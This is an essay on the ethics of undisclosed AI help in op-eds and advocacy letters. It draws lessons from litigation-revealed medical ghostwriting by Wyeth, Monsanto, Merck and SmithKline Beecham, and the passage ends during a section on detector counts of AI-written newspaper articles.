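# Undisclosed AI help in persuasive writing and the lessons of medical ghostwriting

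## What a name on a text tells the reader

Ghostwriting is writing a text that another person signs. Politicians, executives and celebrities have long used it for speeches, memoirs and newspaper columns, and AI chatbots now offer something close to it to anyone, at little or no cost. It raises particular difficulties in advocacy writing, which is meant to persuade readers or officials to adopt a view or take an action, such as op-eds, letters to the editor, campaign letters, comments on proposed regulations and manifestos. The signer is the person whose name is on such a text, whoever or whatever wrote it. A hidden contributor is a person, company or AI system that substantially shaped the text but isn't named. Medicine had to deal with hidden contributors well before chatbots existed, after lawsuits revealed the files of drug companies such as Wyeth. Much of the vocabulary for discussing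 AI-written opinion pieces comes from medicine.

### Four inferences from a signature

A reader who sees a name on an argument usually assumes that the signer knows the subject, holds the view, and will answer for any errors, and that no hidden interest is behind the text.

American advertising law rests on much the same reasoning. The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) give the example of a tyre maker that hires a well-known racing driver to praise its tyres on television. Viewers recognise the driver, so many will assume that the driver believes in the tyres and knows enough about them to have an opinion. Under the Guides, an endorsement must therefore reflect the endorser's honest opinion, and endorsers may be liable for claims they know or should know to be deceptive. The Guides cover only commercial advertising, so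 they don't apply to a letter about a council vote, though readers probably make similar assumptions about both.

Suppose a town council is considering a ban on gas connections in new houses, and the local paper prints a letter against it. The signer, Joan Petrie, describes herself as a retired respiratory nurse. She cites three studies of indoor air, calls the health case for the ban weak and asks councillors to vote no. Any one of the four conclusions about Petrie can be wrong even if the other three are right.

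In one version of the story, Petrie opposes the ban, has no tie to anyone who profits from gas and would gladly correct a mistake, but she has never opened the studies. A chatbot found and summarised them, and she could not explain what they measured. In a second version, she knows the research well but has no opinion on the ban. She enjoys seeing her name in the paper and sent whichever letter the editor seemed most likely to print. In a third, she knows the studies, means every word and wrote the letter herself, but the gas company pays her a monthly consulting fee. In a fourth, she is informed, sincere and independent, but when a doctor points out that one figure is wrong by a factor of ten, she replies that the software must have put it there and that she has nothing to add.

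*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) offers a general account of why a letter like Petrie's can be evidence of what is in its writer's mind. It defines a "mental proof" as an observable action that certifies an unobservable fact about someone's mind, and describes two mechanisms behind it. The first is costly signalling, an idea from economics and biology. An action separates two kinds of people if it is worth doing for one kind and not for the other. If a competent letter on indoor air takes a nurse an evening and a layman three weeks, few laymen will bother, and the letter is decent evidence of expertise. A tool that halves both times leaves some of that difference in place, but one that cuts both to ten minutes removes it. The second mechanism is the "proof of knowledge" from cryptography, a procedure in which an honest party can always convince a checker and an impostor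 almost never can. Examinations work roughly like this, and so does a detailed letter, as long as it is hard to write one without the knowledge. Wojtowicz and DeDeo add that interaction helps the checker, which suggests that a public hearing, where councillors can question Petrie, will be more reliable evidence than her letter.

Their theory covers what readers infer about a writer's knowledge and conviction. It helps much less with the other two inferences, because good prose has never shown that nobody paid the writer to take a position, or that the writer will stand by a figure when someone challenges it. For those, readers depend on editors, disclosure rules and what they already know about the person who signed the text.

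One might expect readers to have adjusted by now, trusting all writing a little less. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, set out what such an adjustment would look like:

I_U = p_H × I_H + p_AI × I_AI

A reader who doesn't know whether a person or an AI system wrote a message should average the impressions they would form of the sender in each case, weighted by how likely each case is. If they would rate a sender 6 for writing unaided and 4 for using AI, and the odds are even, they should settle on 5. Zhu and Molnar gave 647 Americans hypothetical emails and varied what they knew about the origin of each. Participants who learned that AI had written the message thought worse of the sender. Those who learned nothing about its origin formed nearly the same impressions as those who knew the sender had written it alone, as though there were almost no chance that AI had been used.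 Yet 46% of the same participants had used such tools to write messages in the previous two weeks. That figure counts people, not messages, so the correct weight for AI use may be well below one half, but it is not negligible. The emails were personal and professional, not political, and readers of an opinion page may be warier.

Readers also expect different things from different bylines. According to Talking Biz News' *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, Paul Gigot, who edits the editorial page of *The Wall Street Journal*, forbids staff to let AI draft a column. He calls the question more complicated for outside contributors, who are not professional writers. People read a staff columnist partly for the prose, but they read an investor or a nurse for other reasons.

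### Degrees of machine help

"Written with AI" can describe anything from a corrected comma to a letter that the signer has not read. Correcting spelling and grammar leaves all four inferences roughly unchanged. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which heavy use of AI made an apology seem less sincere, but light use for spelling or grammar did not. Anything beyond that level is machine co-authorship, which means using an AI system to rewrite a text, draft it or supply its argument.

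The mildest form of undisclosed AI help is polishing, in which the system rewrites a draft whose argument and content came from a person. If Petrie wrote the draft, the polished letter still reflects her knowledge and opinion, although a reader who takes fluent prose as a sign of a trained mind will overrate her. Readers may also misjudge what she believes if the rewrite slightly changes the strength of her claims. If she wrote that the evidence "seems thin to me", the system may change this to "does not exist", and she may sign the letter without noticing.

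When the system drafts from notes, Petrie supplies the points and the system writes the sentences that connect them, often adding facts she never mentioned. Readers then have less reason to infer that she knows the subject, at least for the added parts. It is also harder for her to answer for the text, because she has to check claims whose source she may not know. When the system supplies the argument, she brings only a conclusion or a topic, and readers have almost no basis for inferring that she knows the subject. Whether she believes the argument is harder to judge, since people can honestly adopt an argument that someone else made if they find it persuasive.

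In the extreme case, a campaign generates several hundred different letters and finds a different person to sign each one. Every signer may be sincere, but the official who opens the letters infers that several hundred people reached this view separately and cared enough to write. Wojtowicz and DeDeo call this inference social proof and note that it is especially strong where coordination seems unlikely. Varied wording makes coordination look unlikely. This mainly damages the inference about interests by creating false independence, the mistaken impression that an argument comes from someone with no tie to the party it serves.

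*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades each segment of a text by how generative AI was used. The grades are G0 (no generative AI), G1 (completion of the writer's own text), G2 (a simple prompt), G3 (a detailed prompt that specifies such things as tone, structure or argumentative goals), G4 (a back-and-forth conversation) and G5 (a designed pipeline of several steps). They record the procedure, which a signer can report fairly precisely, but they do not match what readers want to know. A one-line request for "a letter against the gas ban" is only G2, even though the whole argument comes from the machine. If Petrie spends an hour in conversation with the AI and rejects nine drafts, the grade is G4, but the final letter may be very much hers.

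In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 participants short descriptions of imaginary writing situations and asked whether the writer needed to disclose the use of AI. Participants saw more need when the writer could not have produced AI's contribution alone, when much of the output went straight into the final text, and when the writer let the system lead. Readers saw more need than writers did. The two groups differed on the last factor. When the writer followed the system's lead, readers saw more need for disclosure, but people imagining themselves as the writer saw less. If this holds for advocacy, people who sign a text will be least inclined to disclose AI help when AI supplied the argument. The study covered texts meant for evaluation, learning and entertainment, so it bears only indirectly on persuasion.

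The amount of effort the writer put in made no significant difference to these judgements, which is odd if effort makes writing credible. Readers do care about effort in other settings. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 103 of the comments readers made after learning of AI's involvement complained of missing effort or agency, and 144 concerned lost credibility and expertise. These results are compatible, because a reader can think less of a writer for making little effort without believing that the writer has to disclose the AI help.

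### Ghosts, guests, speechwriters and pseudonyms

A ghost author is someone who contributed enough to be listed as an author or acknowledged, but whom the text does not name. The World Association of Medical Editors' *Ghost Writing Initiated by Commercial Companies* (2005) calls the practice "dishonest and unacceptable". A ghost author need not have written any of the text. Wager (2007), in *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians*, discusses a study of 44 industry-initiated drug trials in which 75% of the publications had ghost authors, all of them statisticians.

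A guest author is the reverse, a named author who did too little of the work to count as one. Ghosts and guests often appear together, because a company that wants to hide its writer needs another name for the byline. In the typical arrangement described in *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts*, writers financed by industry produce the article and academics who provided little or no input take the credit. The guest is valuable because of what readers infer from the name. In *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?*, a published debate (Gøtzsche, Kassirer and colleagues, 2009), Peter Gøtzsche recalls a colleague who said that in his country it mattered more to know a paper's authors than its methods, since some professors would lend their names to almost anything for enough money.

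An acknowledged writer does the same drafting as a ghostwriter, but the article names the writer and ideally the writer's employer. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets the authorship criteria that many journals use. Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires authors to contribute substantially to the design of the work or to its data, draft or critically review the text, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. Someone who helps only with the writing is acknowledged instead. Gøtzsche disagrees and argues that medical writers should be authors because nobody can write up a study without interpreting it, but Wager reports that many writers feel unable to take public responsibility for research they did not conduct. The ICMJE rules treat AI like an acknowledged writer. Authors must disclose its use, and a chatbot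 cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity or originality. ICMJE's January update (2026) added a separate section on AI in publishing.

The boundary is not always so clear. In the debate that Gøtzsche opened, Jerome Kassirer asks whether a physician may hire a science writer to conduct an interview, write a paper from it and hand it over for the physician to sign. If a chatbot took the science writer's place, this would be drafting from notes.

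Speechwriters seem to be an exception, since hardly anyone objects to them. *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession* (Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024) recounts that Alexander Hamilton ghostwrote George Washington's Farewell Address. The usual defence is that audiences know speechwriters exist. The communication scholar Ernest Bormann nevertheless called the practice deceitful, because speakers use another person's words to build up their own standing. Most of the twenty speechwriters Świątczak-Wasilewska surveyed rejected that charge, and one called it "ridiculous". They are hardly neutral judges of their own trade, which makes it more telling that they did see an ethical problem when speaker and writer barely work together, and when lobbyists or sponsors write the speech.

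There is less agreement about whether the same tolerance should extend to print. In 2009 the media blogger Dan Kennedy complained that the *Boston Globe* had not done enough to make sure that four Senate candidates wrote their own op-eds. In remarks quoted in Pro Rhetoric's *Is there an ethical distinction between ghostwriting and speechwriting?* (2009), he argued that a candidate at least has to say the words of a speech but might never even see a ghostwritten op-ed. A commenter found this naive because op-ed pages were full of articles by politicians' staff. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) makes the same observation about big names and adds that public relations firms also ghostwrite for them. But insiders' knowledge of this convention does little to protect ordinary readers.

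Unlike all of these, a pseudonym borrows nobody's reputation, though it can still hide a writer's stake in the matter. Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay signed the *Federalist* essays "Publius", and readers could judge the argument but had no known career to rely on.

### Naming the tool and naming the interest

Tool disclosure means telling readers that an AI system helped write a text, and how. Interest disclosure means telling them who paid for the text, commissioned it or stands to gain from it. Medical ghostwriting usually hid both the writer and the sponsor the writer worked for. The World Association of Medical Editors still treats disclosing each as a separate duty. It says authors should list everyone who took part, including those who only wrote, and state how the work was funded.

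With AI, a writer can disclose the tool without disclosing the interest behind the text, or the reverse. If Petrie added a line to her letter saying that a chatbot drafted it, readers would still not know about the gas company's fee. If she declared only the fee, they would still assume she had read three studies she never opened. Disclosing the chatbot affects what readers infer about her knowledge and, more weakly, her beliefs. Declaring the fee corrects only the false impression that she is independent. Neither disclosure obliges her to correct a wrong figure.

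American advertising rules are concerned almost entirely with the endorser's interests. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of material connections* (2025) requires an advertisement to reveal any link between endorser and seller that might affect the endorsement's credibility and that the audience would not expect. The endorsement need not be in the endorser's own words unless the advertisement presents it that way, but it must not distort the endorser's opinion.

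Courts face a similar problem with amicus briefs, which outsiders file in support of one side of a case. An amicus is useful partly because it is independent, and the more a party controls the brief, the more likely it is to be "another brief of the party in disguise", in the words of the Boston Bar Association's *Party Funded Amicus Briefs in Massachusetts*. The US Supreme Court's rule, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court Rule 37*, therefore requires the brief to state whether a party's lawyer wrote any of it and whether a party or its lawyer helped to pay for it. The authorship statement is meant to expose ties to a party, and the rule makes no distinction between text drafted by a junior associate and text drafted by a program.

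Disclosing interests also has drawbacks. The Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules (2026), which drafts rules for the federal appeals courts, proposed that organisations filing friend-of-the-court briefs name recent members who contributed more than $100 towards them. After objections that exposure might scare off both members and organisations, it voted 5–1, with one abstention, to drop the requirement.

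Proposals on disclosing AI help in advocacy fall into four groups. The first would have signers tell readers when an AI system helped and what it did. The second would have them declare only their interests, because a financial backer gives readers a reason for doubt that a drafting program does not. The third would not require them to name the tool. Gigot, quoted in Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026), instead asks whether a piece reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing and credibility to make it. The fourth would rely less on signers' candour and have AI companies build provenance marks into their tools, which would record how a text was produced through information attached to the text or hidden in its wording.

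## What court documents revealed about ghostwritten medical articles

In American civil cases, each side has to give the other its relevant internal files, some of which later become public. Much of the detailed evidence about medical ghostwriting came out this way, since the companies and the academics who put their names on the papers had little reason to describe the arrangement. The Stanford professor John Ioannidis told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by Seed Daily, that ghostwritten papers are "very difficult to unearth unless one goes really deep in litigation cases". Because the files cover only products that ended up in large lawsuits, they can't show how common the practice was. Several of the researchers who analysed them also worked for plaintiffs' lawyers, though the memos and emails they quote are the companies' own.

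### From publication plan to doctor's desk

The fullest record concerns Wyeth, which sold the menopause treatments Premarin, an oestrogen pill, and Prempro, which combined it with a second hormone. More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued over breast cancer they developed while taking Prempro. The journal *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* intervened in the litigation and persuaded the court to unseal about 1,500 documents. Fugh-Berman, who had first read the documents as a paid expert witness in the case, used them in *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (2010) to reconstruct how Wyeth's articles came about.

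The evidence for hormone therapy weakened during these years. A 1998 trial in women with heart disease found that the treatment did not prevent further cardiovascular problems. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large trial in healthy women, found that the treatment raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke and did not prevent heart disease, although it did reduce fractures.

Wyeth worked most closely with DesignWrite, a company that produces medical articles and events for drug makers. In its 1997 publication plan, DesignWrite proposed full-length reviews along with editorials, letters and comments, which journals could print quickly. Reviews were especially useful where no trial supported a claim. DesignWrite noted in one presentation that reviews could spread messages that "fill the gaps not addressed by current studies". American law barred Wyeth from advertising the drugs for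 unapproved uses such as preventing dementia, but regulators did not treat journal articles as advertising. Wyeth's marketing department met monthly about publications, and in 2002 management asked for at least one study a month.

Fugh-Berman's *Ghostwriting 101* reproduces the timetable from a plan that DesignWrite sent Wyeth in August 1996. Wyeth would supply a report of the data. DesignWrite would spend two weeks on an outline and four to eight weeks on a first draft, and Wyeth would review each for two weeks. DesignWrite would then take two or three weeks to incorporate the company's comments. Only then, 12 to 17 weeks after the work began, would the academic who was to sign the article receive it, with two weeks to review it. DesignWrite told Wyeth that it would write the manuscript and "recruit a suitable well-recognized expert to lend his/her name as author".

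The 1996 plan set the price of a review article at $20,000. In 1997, Wyeth assigned DesignWrite 20 reviews at that price, for a total of $400,000. The fee later rose to $25,000 per review, and four reports on trials of low-dose Prempro also cost $25,000 each. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the signers were paid for signing, but they gained a publication, which helps an academic career.

DesignWrite and Wyeth decided an article's messages before anyone wrote it. The planning documents survive, so we can compare some of these messages with the sentences doctors eventually read. HRT and HT both mean hormone therapy, and OCs are oral contraceptives.

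| Article | Planned message | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| DiSaia, on breast cancer survivors (2001) | Oestrogen "does not appear to increase risk of recurrence" | Hormone therapy "does not negatively affect breast cancer recurrence or survival" |
| Patient handout (2001) | "Connect HRT to OCs and the comfort level that many women have with OCs" | The "same hormones found in birth control pills, only at much lower doses" |
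| Eden, on progestins (2003) | "why progestins may not be responsible for the incidence of breast cancer" | Studies "have not provided a physiologic foundation to implicate progestin" |
| Warren, on risks and benefits (2004) | Highlight "the class effects of all HT products" | The trial's findings "can be generalized to all postmenopausal hormone replacement therapy products" |

A signer who already held these views might have written similar sentences unprompted, but that is harder to believe of two articles about raloxifene, a rival osteoporosis drug from a class called SERMs. In 1999 Curtis signed the first, which stressed that the risks of the new SERMs needed better study. But Wyeth was developing its own SERM, and the planners decided that DesignWrite should suggest that "future SERMs may be better". In 2001 Curtis signed the second, which said that doctors "eagerly anticipated" improved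 SERMs.

Marketing staff commented on drafts too. In 2003 DesignWrite told a Wyeth physician that the marketing team wanted the metabolic data kept out of the main paper on a new hormone combination, because including them would make the paper useless for promotion. When journals sent back reviewers' criticisms, DesignWrite's writers often drafted the replies. One reviewer wanted to change a sentence that described the "absence of a definitive causal relationship" between oestrogen therapy and breast cancer. In the reply it drafted, DesignWrite called the suggestion "not justified". Reviewers assume that the scientists named on a paper are the ones defending it, but this defence came from a contractor whose client wanted the sentence kept.

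Sales representatives could take copies of the published articles to doctors. Wyeth also planned to give at least seven of the ghostwritten publications to its medical science liaisons, the company physicians and pharmacologists who answer doctors' questions. A doctor who asked Wyeth about breast cancer might therefore receive an article that seemed independent but that Wyeth had commissioned.

### A supplement for 128,000 physicians

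*Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Breast Health*, a supplement to *Women's Health in Primary Care*, began with an "Expert Forum" in Philadelphia in April 2001. Wyeth and DesignWrite invited the speakers, assigned their topics and listed the messages the talks should convey, including that the evidence linking hormone therapy to breast cancer "is weak". DesignWrite then turned the speakers' slides into draft articles and submitted them to the journal. Two reviewers commented on the drafts, and one later signed a ghostwritten article for Wyeth.

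A member of Wyeth's marketing staff suggested that the introduction should "unobtrusively acknowledge the conflict of recent years" so that physicians would be open to reading on. The supplement also included a test that doctors could take for continuing-education credit. One question was about the most consistent finding of research on hormone therapy and breast cancer risk. Judging by the text, the intended answer was most likely that users had lower mortality.

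Fugh-Berman reports that Wyeth paid $413,140.60 for the meeting, the supplement and its accreditation. The supplement went to 128,000 physicians, so Wyeth spent about $3.23 per recipient. Each physician received a set of expert articles, a handout for patients and an exam.

The supplement acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth and said the opinions were the authors' own, but it didn't mention DesignWrite, which had received $25,000 per article. A careful reader would have known that Wyeth paid and might have discounted the articles a little, but would still have wrongly assumed that independent specialists had used the company's money to write up their own views. The word "unrestricted" encouraged that mistake.

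### Signers who pushed back

Not every academic signed without objecting. DesignWrite recruited Sandra Leiblum for a review of hormones and sexuality after menopause. Karen Mittleman, who supervised the company's writers, told her: "The beauty of this process is that we become your postdocs!" Leiblum seemed puzzled by the offer and asked whether she would be "more of an 'editor'" than the main writer. When she saw the material, she complained that it contained "many factual errors" and gave too much weight to hormones and too little to relationships. She agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had made the many changes she requested.

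Another signer was so firm that DesignWrite warned its writer that the signer's additions would "probably have to stay no matter what". That signer later tried and failed to have the ghostwriter credited as a co-author. A third sent a manuscript to a journal without waiting for approval, so DesignWrite sent an updated draft and asked that its revisions be included where possible.

Some of these people did real intellectual work, so not all of them were guest authors in the full sense. Signers could correct errors in the draft, but Wyeth had already chosen the subject and usually the conclusion. Planners let one signer shorten a paper on early bone loss and aim it at practising doctors, as long as it still presented hormone therapy as the most cost-effective prevention. Leiblum made corrections to her article, but the version published in 2004 contained a passage linking the loss of oestrogen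 to lower self-esteem and sexual desire. Sexual health was among the themes of Wyeth's 2003 plan.

### The glyphosate review and its retraction

The best-known recent case concerns Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate weedkiller. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* concluding that Roundup posed no health risk to humans under expected conditions of use. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, put glyphosate in its "probably carcinogenic" category in 2015. People with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma sued Monsanto, and in 2017 its internal emails became public.

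*Roundup litigation discovery documents* (Krimsky and Gillam, 2018) quotes the most important document at length. In it, the Monsanto scientist William Heydens discussed in February 2015 papers that might counter the classification the company expected from IARC. He suggested bringing in outside experts only for contentious subjects and ghostwriting the other sections. Monsanto would save money "by us doing the writing", and the outsiders "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

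The email is strong but incomplete evidence. Heydens wrote it in passing, 15 years after the review appeared. In Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes point to other messages in which Monsanto employees praised one another for their work on the manuscript, including "writing" it. However, New York Medical College, where Williams worked, said in 2017 that it had found "no evidence" of a breach of its ghostwriting policy.

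The review itself thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" to its exposure assessments and named staff who had given "scientific support". Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says this was adequate disclosure. Christopher Borgert, a pharmacologist and consultant whose clients have included both companies, goes further in Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026). He says that, given his experience in the field, he would expect Monsanto employees to have supplied the authors with written summaries of the studies, and that people who know Williams well laugh at the idea of someone putting words in his mouth. He could not say how a typical reader would understand the acknowledgment. Asked about the arrangement Heydens described, he conceded that the Monsanto staff "probably should have been authors" if it really happened that way, but would not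 call it ghostwriting because the paper had acknowledged them. The dispute is partly about whether it is enough to name someone while understating what they did. A reader who sees thanks for "scientific support" will probably assume that the staff provided data and advice rather than wrote parts of the paper.

Exposing the ghostwriting had little effect for eight years. According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), other publications had cited the review 614 times when it was retracted. Kaurov and Oreskes found that it was among the top 0.1% of glyphosate papers by citations, and that public health agencies cited it without caveats after 2017. When some Wikipedia editors tried to note its origins, others overruled them on the grounds that a peer-reviewed journal had published it and never retracted it.

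In July 2025, Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review. Martin van den Berg, the journal's co-editor-in-chief, said this was the first complaint to reach him directly, and he retracted the review late that year. Most of his reasons concerned Monsanto employees' apparent role as unnamed co-writers. He also objected that the review based its conclusions about cancer on unpublished Monsanto studies when other studies existed. In a passage of the retraction notice quoted by the nutrition scholar Nestle (2026), he raised the possibility of undisclosed payments from Monsanto. He took no position in the notice on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

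In July 2026, 66 researchers demanded that the journal reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argue that van den Berg showed neither fraud nor scientific error. They say the review omitted some studies because its authors had no access to other companies' data, that the authors disclosed this, and that later assessments with fuller data reached similar conclusions. They call retraction without a scientific flaw "censorship". Van den Berg has refused to reverse the retraction.

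Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* reported in June 2026 that Taylor & Francis was examining a 2013 review by Larry Kier and David Kirkland and a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim. Kirkland says that the 2013 paper "was not ghostwritten" and that he and Kier had sole responsibility for it. Christian Strupp, a co-author of the 2015 paper, stands by that review.

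The evidence on these papers is more mixed than for the 2000 review. Heydens' email mentions Greim, Kier and Kirkland only as people whose names Monsanto might add to a future paper. In a memo, the Monsanto toxicologist David Saltmiras said he "ghost wrote" the 2015 review. But as Bayer points out, the article lists Saltmiras as a co-author and identifies him as a Monsanto employee. If he did most of the writing, readers may have misjudged how the authors divided the work, but they could see that Monsanto had taken part. The editorial's 66 signers include Greim and the current editor-in-chief of the journal that published both papers.

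### How the articles created false independence

Most plainly, ghostwriting hides a company's interest in an article from its readers. Joseph Ross and colleagues studied this using about 250 documents from lawsuits over Vioxx, a Merck painkiller. For clinical trials, Merck employees prepared manuscripts, sometimes with publishing companies, and then recruited academics, often as first or second author. For reviews, which tell doctors how to interpret the evidence, Merck's marketing staff planned the articles, hired companies to write them and offered honoraria to academics, who were often the only named author. Of 24 trial reports, 22 disclosed Merck's funding, but only 36 of 72 reviews disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author.

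There are reasons to be cautious about those counts. A columnist in The Rheumatologist searched the same documents and confirmed some cases of ghostwriting, but found nothing connecting several of the implicated rheumatologists' articles with Merck. If some of the 72 reviews had no sponsor to declare, the true rate of concealment was lower. Steven Ferris, a psychiatry professor who signed one of the trial papers, told American Medical News in 2008 that he had played a substantial role in preparing it. Several members of Ross's team disclosed that they had been paid consultants to people suing Merck.

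A declaration of interests can also be false. In 2016 a journal published a set of papers on glyphosate by expert panels, and Monsanto acknowledged hiring the consultancy that organised them. The declaration stated that no Monsanto employee had reviewed the manuscripts before submission. Krimsky and Gillam quote emails in which Heydens sent the consultancy edits to the draft and told it "what I think should stay, what can go".

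Borrowed authority depends on whose name the company obtains. A study by David Healy and Dinah Cattell, published alongside the commentary *Increasing the trust in scientific authorship* (2003), examined articles about Pfizer's antidepressant Zoloft. A document from a communications agency listed 85 articles in progress, some with a finished first draft but authors still "to be determined". Healy and Cattell compared the 55 that appeared between 1998 and 2000 with 41 articles on the drug from 1998 that the agency had not handled. The academics who signed the agency's articles averaged 70 publications in the Medline database, compared with 37 for the other authors. Other papers cited the agency's articles about 20 times each and the comparison articles fewer than 8 times each, even when letters were excluded from the comparison group. Famous names don't explain all of that gap, since the agency's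 articles were longer and included many more clinical trials. The agency also may not have written all of them, since its document marked only 23 of the 85 as possibly originating with communications agencies.

A company can also use one commissioned draft to produce articles under several names. In 1999 Gerald Burr of Wyeth answered a question about reusing commissioned papers. He wrote that colleagues could not just put another name on an article, but they could "plagiarize the way we did when we wrote papers in college". He said they should give new signers Mittleman's draft from before the earlier signer's changes and let them make their own. Burr supplied five drafts for this purpose.

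Suppose a doctor thinks a drug is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that an independent expert is twice as likely to write a reassuring review if it is safe as if it isn't. After one such review, the doctor should put the odds at 2 to 1 in favour of safety. Five independent reviews would raise the odds to 32 to 1 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). If all five were based on one draft, they should count as one review, which leaves the odds at 2 to 1. If the company would have ordered the reassuring reviews whatever the evidence showed, the odds should stay even.

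Control over which questions are asked is harder to detect, because a paper can leave out important facts even when every sentence and figure in it is accurate. Wyeth's planners picked topics such as skin, eyesight and Parkinson's disease, and doctors saw a literature full of possible benefits. In the Zoloft case, Healy and Cattell found that six of the agency's published articles dealt with children. Only one of them mentioned a suicidal act, although six such acts had occurred among the young patients who took the drug in the underlying studies.

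The last mechanism is that nobody ends up answerable for the text. The clearest example is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant Paxil in adolescents. For *Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting*, McHenry and Jureidini (2008) drew on about 10,000 pages of internal files they had reviewed for a law firm involved in the litigation. The drug had failed on both primary outcomes, the measures that researchers choose in advance as the main test of a treatment. Its maker, SmithKline Beecham, paid a communications agency $17,250 to produce a journal article. The agency's Sally Laden wrote the first draft from a synopsis of the company's report, which was more than 1,400 pages long.

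Her draft listed eight primary outcomes instead of the original two. Paxil had failed on both of the original outcomes, but it beat the placebo on four of the eight. When lawyers asked Laden under oath why the number had changed, she said she did not know. A company statistician objected that the list was misleading, but the only result was that its label changed from "Primary" to "Depression Related". The original two outcomes came back during peer review, but the article presented one of them so that it looked positive. McHenry and Jureidini could not determine who was responsible for either distortion.

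The article appeared in 2001 with 22 named authors, two of them company employees. It disclosed the company's funding and credited Laden with "editorial assistance". Martin Keller, the first author, testified that his ideas had generated the first draft and that Laden's part was typing. Laden testified that she wrote the draft before they had discussed it. After reading an early version, Keller told her she had done "a superb job" and enclosed "rather minor changes". McHenry and Jureidini judged that at least ten of the named authors had made no recognisable contribution to the text. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) notes that the authors have denied the article was ghostwritten.

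Correction has been very slow, with so many people involved and none clearly in charge. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline, as the company had become, paid $3 billion to settle charges that included helping to publish a misleading article. A 2015 reanalysis of the trial found the drug "ineffective and unsafe" for adolescents. The journal attached its first warning, an expression of concern, in September 2025, when the paper had 451 citations. In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit that sought to force a retraction. The journal's review was still unfinished that spring, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

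### Whether a ghostwritten argument may still be sound

One objection is that who wrote an argument has no bearing on whether it is true. Borgert and colleagues rely on this when they ask for scientific rebuttals of the glyphosate review instead of speculation about its authorship. They are right logically, and the cases support them to some extent. The Paxil article reached a false conclusion, but many regulators still share the glyphosate review's conclusion, though IARC does not. An agency that has the underlying studies can also judge the evidence without considering the byline. Borgert reports that the European Food Safety Authority considered the allegation and decided that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment, since some 20 years of later research supported the same conclusion.

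Most readers of a review article have to trust that its authors looked at the relevant studies and weighed them fairly, because the article, unlike a mathematical proof, doesn't contain everything needed to check it. Many of Wyeth's sentences were cautious and hard to fault individually. For example, studies of hormone therapy and breast cancer did disagree before 2002. Wyeth's influence showed in the choice of which uncertainties to stress and which to pass over, where readers depend most on the author's judgement.

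Readers often accept a paper's conclusions even when it contains the evidence to check them. McHenry and Jureidini believe that the Paxil manuscript contained enough data for the journal to see that the paper's conclusions were misleading. They then looked at 153 later articles, most presumably written by specialists, that discussed whether the drug had worked in the trial. Sixty-eight repeated false claims that it had, 54 were likely to leave readers with too favourable an impression, and only 31 reported the result accurately.

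Borgert also argues that nobody is free of conflicts of interest. He says academic toxicologists publish papers and win grants by finding harm, while a careful study that finds none attracts little attention. This is a reasonable warning against treating a university affiliation as proof of neutrality. But readers who know that professors like striking results can allow for that bias. They can also allow for a company's interest in its own product, as long as they know the company wrote the article.

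Healy and Cattell saw some advantages in professional writers, whose articles are probably better written. More trial results may also be published than if busy clinicians had to write them up. An acknowledged writer would provide the same benefits, so they don't justify leaving the writer's name off.

Discovering that a paper was ghostwritten gives readers a reason to stop counting the signature as evidence and to judge the claim on whatever data they can examine, but it doesn't refute the paper. For the 2000 glyphosate review, those data are the unpublished Monsanto studies it relied on, which few of the people who cited it can have seen.

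## How AI help has entered opinion pages and letters to officials

Lawsuits opened the drug companies' files, but no comparable archive exists for people who write op-eds with a chatbot. Most of the evidence comes from signers who admitted using AI when reporters asked, and from AI-text detectors, programs that estimate from the wording alone whether an AI system wrote a text.

### Counts of flagged articles

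The largest count comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by University of Maryland researchers. The team used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers had published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged roughly 9% of them as partly or fully AI-generated.

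Much of this AI use had little to do with persuasion. In a longer preprint of the paper (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), weather reports had the highest AI scores of any topic. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

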